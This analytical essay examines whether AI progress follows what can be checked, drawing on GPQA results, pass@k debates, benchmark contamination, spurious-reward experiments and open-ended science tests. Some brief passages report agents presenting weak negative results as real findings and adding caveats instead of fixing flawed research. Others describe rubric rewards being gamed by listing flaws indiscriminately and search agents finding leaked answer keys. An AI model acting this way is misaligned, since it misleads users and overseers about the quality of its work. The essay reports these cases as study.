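If an ordinary model already gets the right answer some of the time, training may only need to make its good attempts more common. Balachandran and colleagues tested for this unused ability by running each model five times on every question and counting it as solved if any attempt was right. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o's best-of-five score was the lowest of the nine models, but it was within 3.5 points of the best reasoning model's average score on a single attempt. They concluded that much of the improvement could have come from simpler training that only taught ordinary models to pick out their best attempts.

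Guessing makes this result much less impressive. With four options, the chance that five random guesses all miss is 0.75⁵, or about 24%, so someone who knew no science would get a best-of-five score of about 76%, close to the 76–78% that the best reasoning models averaged.

GPT-4o's best-of-five score was about 74%, slightly worse than random guessing. If it had known a third of the answers and guessed the rest at random on each attempt, it would have scored about 84%. It must often have repeated the same wrong answer, so the 74% doesn't show how often at least one of its five attempts contained a sound solution.

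The other tests in the study support this suspicion. The gap was also small on SpatialMap, a multiple-choice test about the positions of objects on a map. It was large on two sets of competition mathematics problems and on two kinds of logic and route-planning puzzle, none of which is multiple-choice.

Majority voting is a more cautious measure, because lucky guesses rarely win a vote. In OpenAI's table, taking the majority answer from 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's GPQA score by 5.5 points, about a fifth of its gap to o1. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that voting over 64 attempts did not bring the original Qwen model up to s1's level. But voting can miss real ability, since a model that finds the right answer in 20 of 64 attempts can still lose the vote if it gives the same wrong answer more often. A fifth therefore probably underestimates what better selection could achieve, while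 the best-of-five figure certainly overestimates it.

### Does the training add any ability?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them solve familiar kinds more reliably. They usually study this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue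 and colleagues concluded that the training makes models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but narrows the range of problems they can solve.

Pass@128 is the share of problems a model solves at least once in 128 attempts. A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 128. If training raises that rate to 60%, the single-attempt score rises sharply while pass@128 hardly changes. But if training also makes the model stop using an unusual approach that was the only one to work on another problem, pass@128 falls.

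The result could be misleading if the original models were reaching right answers through bad reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

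They also proved that rewarding right answers makes correct reasoning more common. Their main assumption was that correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does.

The two groups disagree about how often the original models reached correct answers by luck. Yue and colleagues had people read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. The original model had at least one sound solution for five of the six AIME 2024 problems the readers could judge, and for 24 of 25 problems on GSM8K, an easier test. Wen and colleagues had a small language model check the reasoning in each solution several times, and they read some of the hardest cases themselves. The human readers in the first study were probably more accurate than the language model, but six problems are too few to settle the disagreement.

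Lucky answers also can't explain Yue and colleagues' coding results, because a program that passes every test case is very unlikely to be a guess. For coding, Wen and colleagues instead cite AceReason-Nemotron, a model trained by a different group. It kept a lead over the model it was trained from on recent coding problems, even when both had many attempts.

The amount and variety of training may explain part of the disagreement. AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in The Decoder, objected that many of the models Yue and colleagues tested had trained on only two sets of mathematics problems, too narrow a base for conclusions about the limits of reinforcement learning. Yang Yue replied that the study was about models trained by reinforcement learning alone, and that OpenAI's models were probably also trained by imitation and distillation. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement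 Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies on both sides and concluded that longer training, better-designed rewards and a suitable range of subjects can extend what a model is able to solve.

Neither group tested GPQA, where pass@k would be useless without a check on the reasoning, since 16 random guesses include the right option 99% of the time. The closest result is from Minerva, which has many physics problems. Wen and colleagues found no improvement there, even when they counted only answers with correct reasoning. This is some evidence against the idea that mathematical training adds scientific ability, but they attribute the result to their training data, which had only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

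The dispute over whether the model could already find the solutions matters less than it seems for explaining the GPQA rise, because the published scores mostly come from single attempts. If reinforcement learning raised the chance of success from 5% to 60%, it caused the score to rise, even though the model could already find the solution occasionally. In that case, pretraining supplied the ability, but it would rarely have shown up in the score without the later training.

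If Yue and colleagues are right, training on checkable rewards speeds up progress only until the model reliably does what pretraining made possible. Further progress would need better pretraining or distillation from a better model. They found that distillation extended the range of problems a model could solve.

Some of a trained model's gain may come from answering more questions rather than from reasoning. Tu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1 on factual questions and found that V3 gave no usable answer to 480 of them, compared with 81 for R1. On a four-option test with no penalty for mistakes, a model that guesses instead of declining to answer gets about a quarter of the questions it would have skipped right. If GPT-4o had declined to answer 8% of GPQA, guessing would have added two points to its score, a small part of the 27-point gap between it and o1.

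### Leaked questions

Models can also score well because they have seen the test questions before, which researchers call contamination. New editions of an annual exam help reveal it. Balachandran and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B averaged 40% on AIME questions from 1983 to 2024 but only 1% on the 2025 questions, which came out after the model did. The scores of the reasoning models they tested fell by 7 to 30 points, with o1's falling least. Even if the older exams were easier, that could hardly explain a drop from 40% to 1%.

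GPQA has no annual edition, so nobody can make the same comparison. Developers can instead filter their training data. Muennighoff and colleagues removed any training question that shared eight consecutive words with GPQA Diamond. This method catches copies but can miss reworded questions.

Models with web access can also find the answers during the test. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues examined search agents on GPQA, SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the test with its answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Blocking the site lowered accuracy on those questions by about 15%, which changes the score on a whole test by less than half a point. Models that take GPQA without a search tool aren't affected.

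Two patterns in the GPQA results make large-scale memorization unlikely. First, o1 improved far more in physics than in chemistry, though leaked answers should help equally in both. Second, strong models disagree with the answer key on the suspect questions, where a model that had memorized the key would repeat its mistakes. Memorization could still have inflated scores by a few points, especially for recent models, whose developers have had years to collect discussions of the questions.

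### Rewards that shouldn't have worked

The experiments in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) seemed to show that the accuracy of the rewards hardly matters. Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 points, rewarding answers that matched a deliberately wrong answer key raised it by 24.1, and giving rewards at random raised it by 21.4.

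The same random and wrong rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. If such rewards helped models in general, that would be a serious problem for the checkability thesis, since a random reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct.

Shao and colleagues argue that training amplified a habit the Qwen model already had. The model often solved problems by writing code, and it was more accurate when it did, even though it couldn't run the code. With training, the share of its answers that used code rose from 65% to more than 90%, even when the rewards were useless. Random rewards can have this effect because the training method limits how much each update can change the model, and this limit happens to favor answers that were already common. When the researchers removed the limit, random rewards stopped helping.

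In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues proposed a different explanation, that the model had already seen the test. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. It did not do this for any problem in a newer set. They also wrote a program to generate arithmetic problems that the model couldn't have seen. On these, the model improved steadily when trained with accurate rewards, but not with random or wrong ones.

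The two explanations are compatible, since a model might recall a familiar problem more easily when it answers in its usual style. Either way, Qwen models' gains on old mathematics problems are poor evidence that checking works. This is a reason for caution about the experiments that trained models on mathematics alone, in which a Qwen model improved on GPQA and a Gemma model did not.

The experiments with science problems are better evidence that the accuracy of the reward matters. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained a Qwen model on newly written problems, replacing an unreliable checker with a good one raised its GPQA score by about 11 points. If any reward worked equally well, the choice of checker should have made little difference.

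### Scores that rise together

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the rest, so the rise in GPQA scores is weaker evidence than it would be if it were separate from the rise in mathematics and coding scores. Epoch AI compared how pairs of tests rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. Some of this agreement comes from comparing models released years apart, since a 2025 model will beat a 2020 model at almost anything. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) likens the pattern to general intelligence in psychology, where people who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others. Among eight AI tests, all 28 pairs were positively correlated.

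The agreement is close enough for a single number to predict most scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the test's difficulty. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, so a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new results come in.

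The table applies the formula to GPQA Diamond. The capability values are Ho and colleagues' estimates, but the difficulty of 1.8 and slope of 2.4 are rough values chosen here to fit the scores.

| Model | Capability | Score from the formula | Epoch AI's measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 48% | 49% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 67% | 69% |
| o1 | 2.28 | 76% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 88% | 85% |

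A curve with two adjustable values will fit four scores fairly easily, and GPQA is one of the 38 tests used to estimate the models' capabilities. Still, o1 and GPT-4.5 lie close to the same curve, although only o1 was trained to reason at length. GPQA scores rose about as much as the models' results on other tests would predict, with no sign of a special jump in science.

Whatever raised mathematics scores probably raised GPQA scores too, so the GPQA rise adds little for someone who has already counted the mathematics rise as evidence that AI progress follows what can be checked.

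On the combined scale, Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the leading models grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. That was five months before o1, which would suggest an earlier cause, such as better pretraining. But the date is unreliable, because the method also detected a speed-up 38% of the time on average in artificial data that had none. Every model that set a new capability record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so reinforcement learning may well have sustained the faster pace even if it didn't start it.

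Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two explanations for why scores rise together, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, so any training that improves it raises every score. In the contingent explanation, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything. Both explanations would produce much the same pattern of scores.

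In the post's statistical analysis of the scores, a single component accounts for about half of the variation. GPQA Diamond has the largest weight in that component, so it measures the general trend about as well as any one test does. A second, weaker component separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. They tend to be better at tasks such as operating a computer and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Since Anthropic had concentrated on coding, this is slight evidence for the contingent explanation.

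The deep explanation counts against the checkability thesis, because it implies that training on checkable tasks would improve everything else too. The contingent explanation fits the thesis better, because developers would have to train each ability separately and would find that easiest where they could check the results. But a program can score all the tests with the largest weights, so their scores could rise together whether models were improving at everything or only at what a program can check.

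## Scientific work that has no answer key

The most informative test of the checkability thesis is whether AI has improved as fast on scientific work with no answer key as it has on GPQA.

OpenAI made a rough comparison of this kind when it announced o1. Human trainers chose between anonymized responses from GPT-4o and o1-preview to open-ended prompts from many fields. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not in some language tasks. On tests with an answer key, o1-preview led GPT-4o by 23 points on GPQA Diamond and 35 on AIME 2024.

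The votes fit the weak thesis, because o1-preview did best in fields where a program can check much of the work. But long reasoning may not help much with a task such as making a letter sound friendlier, whether or not anyone can check the result. Voters also respond to tone and layout, and OpenAI reported no separate vote on science.

### FrontierScience

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a later test from OpenAI, includes both kinds of science. Its 160 public questions in physics, chemistry and biology are divided into two tracks. Former olympiad medalists and national team coaches wrote the 100 Olympiad questions, which have short answers. Scientists wrote the 60 Research tasks, each meant to take a PhD researcher at least three to five hours.

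GPT-5 grades both tracks. It checks Olympiad responses against the keyed answers and scores Research responses on a ten-point rubric, with at least seven points needed to pass.

One Research task asks how replacing certain nitrogen atoms in a nickel-based dye changes the molecule's properties. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) includes a graded sample response. Five of the criteria, worth one point each, show how the grading works:

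- Limits of the traditional way to make such dyes: 1 point
- How the size of a metal ion affects which product forms: 0 points
- What the molecule's magnetic resonance spectrum reveals: 0.5 points
- How the molecule gains and loses electrons: 0.5 points
- Why one version of the molecule is so reactive: 0 points

That is two points out of five. The response could pass only by earning every remaining point in the rubric.

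In the first results, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad track and 25% on the Research track. LLM Stats' *FrontierScience Research* has since listed a Research score of 38.3% for Meta's Muse Spark. Wizwand's *Scientific research reasoning on FrontierScience Research* lists 20% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet that model scored about 95% on GPQA Diamond, and *ScienceArena* reports that it earned 29.45 of 30 points on the theory problems of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, slightly more than the best human contestant.

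The pass mark exaggerates the gap. Suppose a rubric has ten one-point criteria and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each. A model with a 55% chance passes 27% of the tasks, and one with an 80% chance passes 88%. A score of 25% could therefore come from a model that typically earns more than half the points. *FrontierChallenge* (2026), a test of complete scientific workflows, reports a more extreme case. Average scores in analytical chemistry reached 87.6, yet only one model completed any task in that field, and it passed just 4% of them.

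FrontierScience's Research tasks also have an answer key of sorts. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) points out that the expected result already existed when the test-makers wrote each task. An expert worked out a solution and turned it into a rubric, which may penalize a sound approach that the expert didn't think of.

### Judgment in the life sciences

OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) describes a larger test of professional judgment, with 750 tasks written by 173 scientists with biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry experience. A model might have to reconcile conflicting results, find out why a laboratory procedure is failing or decide which experiment to run next. The grading rubrics have 25 criteria on average, and a response passes if it earns 70% of the points. GPT-5.5 passed 25.7% of the tasks, and GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI developed for the life sciences, passed 36.1%.

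The tasks that should be easiest to check had some of the lowest scores. GPT-Rosalind scored 14.8% on tasks that required a number and 24.0% on tasks that required an exact sequence or molecular structure. It scored 44.8% on tasks that required handling uncertainty and caveats, up from 29.3% for GPT-5.5. We would expect the opposite pattern if ease of checking determined how well models do. OpenAI notes that exact answers may be graded more strictly, since a small calculation error can make the whole response fail.

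These tasks leave out the judgments experts disagree on most, because each task had to have either a verifiable answer or at least 90% agreement among reviewers in the field. A task asking whether to accept the mouse study would not qualify if reviewers split 70 to 30.

### Agents with a research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested judgment in real research by giving an AI agent the central questions of two papers, but not the papers themselves. Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, additional computing credit for experiments and web access. Each paper's original authors then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

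The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, rating them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas much like the authors' own, then tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

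This is some of the best evidence that AI progress follows what can be checked, because the same model handled both the engineering and the judgment within one project. An agent can quickly test whether its code runs, but a poor choice of dataset may never be detected unless an expert points it out.

However, the code only had to work, while the paper had to satisfy reviewers for a conference that rejects most human submissions. The agents also failed at things a program could easily check, such as keeping to a strict page limit. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures, but developers have since released stronger models.

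The agents had their drafts assessed over dozens of rounds by AI reviewers, who raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. This suggests that AI models could already recognize weak research better than they could fix it, so a developer might be able to use such reviews in training.

Agents that choose their own research questions seem to have a similar weakness. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system that produced five papers with no research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but below main-conference standard, and gave them low marks for novelty. Nobody compared these ratings with human decisions, so the ratings are weaker evidence than the verdicts in the Kirgis study.

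In *FrontierChallenge*, every combination of model and software scored lowest on "scope", which covers checking the limits of a conclusion and reasoning about how it could fail. A reviewer of the mouse study needs this skill to decide how much the separate rooms matter.

### Other reasons for a gap

Open-ended tests are newer than GPQA, and their makers often discard tasks that current models do well on. OpenAI did this for both FrontierScience tracks. When GPQA was new, GPT-4 scored about 19% on it after correction for guessing, so a 25% score on a new research test is not unusually low.

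The tasks also take longer and often involve more material. GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of LifeSciBench's text-only tasks but only 28.1% of those with attached files or web links. But length alone doesn't prevent fast progress. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 long workflows taken from researchers' own work, whose results a program can check. The best score at its release in August 2026 was 30%. GPT-6 Astra, released soon afterward, scored 64.6%.

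Grading errors can make progress look slower than it is. Suppose a model improves from solving 20% of tasks to solving 60%, but the grader rejects 10% of correct solutions and accepts 10% of incorrect ones. The measured score rises from 26% to 58%, so a gain of 40 points looks like 32. A perfect model would score only 90%.

Human graders score both GDPval, a test of office work, and the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance jobs. Yet on Epoch AI's podcast, Greg Burnham described GDPval as close to saturated and the Remote Labor Index as nowhere near it. GDPval's tasks are self-contained and usually end in a document, while many of the freelance jobs call for images or other media. The gap between the two seems to depend more on the kind of work than on how hard it is to grade.

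Better scores on science tests may not carry over fully to other scientific work, even when that work is easy to grade. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) compares six models' forecasts of research results, some of them in multiple-choice form. DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-4o by 21 points on GPQA Diamond, but by only 4 to 9 points on the multiple-choice forecasts, depending on the field. OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model did worse than GPT-4o in all five fields. Once a study is published, a forecast of its result is as easy to grade as a GPQA answer, so difficulty of grading can't explain the smaller lead. Perhaps the models had little practice at forecasting, or perhaps careful reasoning helps less when the outcome depends on facts that nobody knows yet.

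Because a gap could have so many other causes, it is weaker evidence than in the earlier illustration. If the probability of a gap under broad growth is 0.6 instead of 0.3, the likelihood ratio falls from 2.67 to 1.33.

### How fast the scores rise

Rates of improvement are more informative than score levels, which depend on how hard and how strict each test is. But percentage points are a poor measure of speed, because a rise from 94% to 96% may take as much progress as a rise from 50% to 60%. Both rises multiply the odds of success (the share of successes divided by the share of failures) by about 1.5. In the formula Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, a given gain in capability multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the model's starting score, provided the tests have the same slope.

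Measured by the change in odds of success, longer reasoning helped GPT-5.2 about equally on both FrontierScience tracks. Raising the model's reasoning effort increased its Olympiad score from 67.5% to 77.1%, multiplying the odds by 1.6, and its Research score from 18% to 25%, multiplying them by 1.5. If OpenAI taught the model to reason mainly on problems with checkable answers, the skill carried over almost fully to open-ended tasks. The result may not hold for every model, since o3 did slightly worse on the Research track at high effort than at medium.

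Newer models improved less evenly. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, the GPQA score rose from 85.7% to 92%, nearly doubling the odds of success, but both models scored 25% on FrontierScience's Research track. If the odds there had risen by the same factor, GPT-5.2 would have scored about 39%. Some of the shortfall may be because OpenAI discarded or rewrote tasks on which its internal models did well, which could have put its newest models at a particular disadvantage.

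OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* allows a broader comparison, because it gives scores for the new model and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on many tests.

| Test | What a response needs | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | The keyed letter | 94.6% | 96.0% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | The keyed answer | 83.0% | 97.6% | 8.3 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Results that pass a program's checks | 22.4% | 64.6% | 6.3 |
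| GeneBench Pro | An answer from genetic data analysis | 32.3% | 37.1% | 1.2 |
| HealthBench Professional | Rubric points | 60.5% | 63.4% | 1.1 |
| LifeSciBench | Rubric points | 59.9% | 60.3% | 1.0 |

Wei helped create HealthBench, which uses rubrics to grade answers about health. The LifeSciBench scores come from a different version of the test, so they aren't comparable with the June pass rates. Scores on GPQA had almost no room left to improve.

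As the thesis predicts, the largest gains were on tests that a program can check, while the rubric scores barely moved despite having plenty of room to rise. GeneBench Pro doesn't fit as well, because its tasks have definite answers and progress was still slow. Rubric scores also combine many partial judgments, so their odds are only roughly comparable with those for pass-or-fail tasks.

GPT-Rosalind shows the opposite pattern. Its odds of passing a LifeSciBench task were 1.6 times those of GPT-5.5. On an earlier test of quantitative genomics, OpenAI reports that it scored 21.6% against GPT-5.5's 20.4%, which is less than 1.1 times the odds. OpenAI designed LifeSciBench partly to guide this model's improvement, so the gain may show what a developer can achieve by concentrating on rubric-graded work. If so, GPT-6 Astra's small gains on the rubric tests could mean only that OpenAI had concentrated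 on other things.

### Rubrics as rewards

A developer can also use a rubric during reinforcement learning. A grading model decides how fully a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the available points that the response earns:

reward = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here w is the number of points a criterion is worth, and m runs from 0 for a criterion that the response misses to 1 for one that it fully meets. A rubric for reviewing the mouse study might look like this:

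- Notices that the two groups lived in separate rooms: 3 points
- Explains how noise or light could have affected the result: 3 points
- Proposes a way to rule this out: 2 points
- Reaches the right verdict on the conclusion: 2 points

Suppose four attempts at a review earn 2, 3, 5 and 6 points. If any reward required seven points, all four would fail and the model would learn nothing from them. If the points are the reward, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 1.58, so the attempts' advantages are −1.26, −0.63, +0.63 and +1.26. Training can then favor the better reviews even though none reaches seven points. Wei includes this kind of "continuous reward" in his list of what makes a task verifiable, and an ordinary GPQA question lacks it.

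This may partly explain why rubric rewards raised a model's GPQA score in Chen and colleagues' experiment, while single right-or-wrong verdicts lowered it. GPQA has an answer key, so the result is evidence that rubrics can make better rewards, but not that they improve scientific judgment.

Rewarding judgment directly is riskier. A model could earn most of the points for the mouse study by listing every flaw it can think of, without deciding which ones matter. A criterion that rewards caveats could encourage models to add them to weak research instead of improving it, as the agents in the Kirgis study did. The last criterion also works only if there is a right verdict. If experts disagree about the mouse study, whoever writes the rubric has to take a side.

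Developers can also construct professional tasks so that parts of them are easy to check. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report on an AI system for long tasks, describes how its makers create office tasks for training. They start by deciding on the underlying facts and the correct result, then spread the facts among old and new files, some of them out of date. The model has to work out which files to trust, and a program can check its figures. The makers keep a task only if independent ways of working out the answer agree, so this method also excludes contested judgments.

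If rubrics and constructed tasks lead to rapid progress in judgment, that would refute the idea that reinforcement learning can never teach models some kinds of expert work, but not the checkability thesis, because developers would have made the work easier to check first. However, supporters could always defend the thesis afterward by pointing to some check that must have helped. A fair test would rate how checkable each task is before training, then see whether models improve faster on the rubric's criteria than on equally important ones that experts had left out.

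### Tests that are hard to grade

In May 2026, Epoch AI argued that researchers should accept tests that are harder to grade if they want those tests to reflect real work. It suggested using competitions and institutions in which people already judge each other. For example, an AI system could try to win a best-paper award, publish in a law review or win a short-story contest. Epoch AI also welcomed the formation of CRUX, the group that later carried out the Kirgis study.

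On the podcast, Burnham was skeptical of having AI models grade on general impressions, though he thought detailed rubrics could work. Tom Adamczewski suggested that academic reviewers might spend 5% or 10% of their reviewing time on AI-written papers, and that AI companies could perhaps pay them for it.

Kirgis and colleagues give reasons not to rely on ordinary peer review. NeurIPS twice had two separate committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that got in, so a fair trial would have to set the number of submissions in advance. Grading at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Epoch AI offers as a model, is more reliable because two judges mark each solution against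 detailed criteria. But the Olympiad's problems have known solutions, so answers to them are much easier to judge than new research.

Epoch AI also recommends problems that no human has solved but whose solutions a program can check. These problems help show whether AI progress depends on having an answer key or only on being able to check the work. OpenAI gives an example from mathematics. For more than a decade, mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that limit to 240, and GPT-6 Astra then helped lower it to 186. Mathematicians can check this result by reading the proof, even though nobody could have put it in an answer key beforehand.
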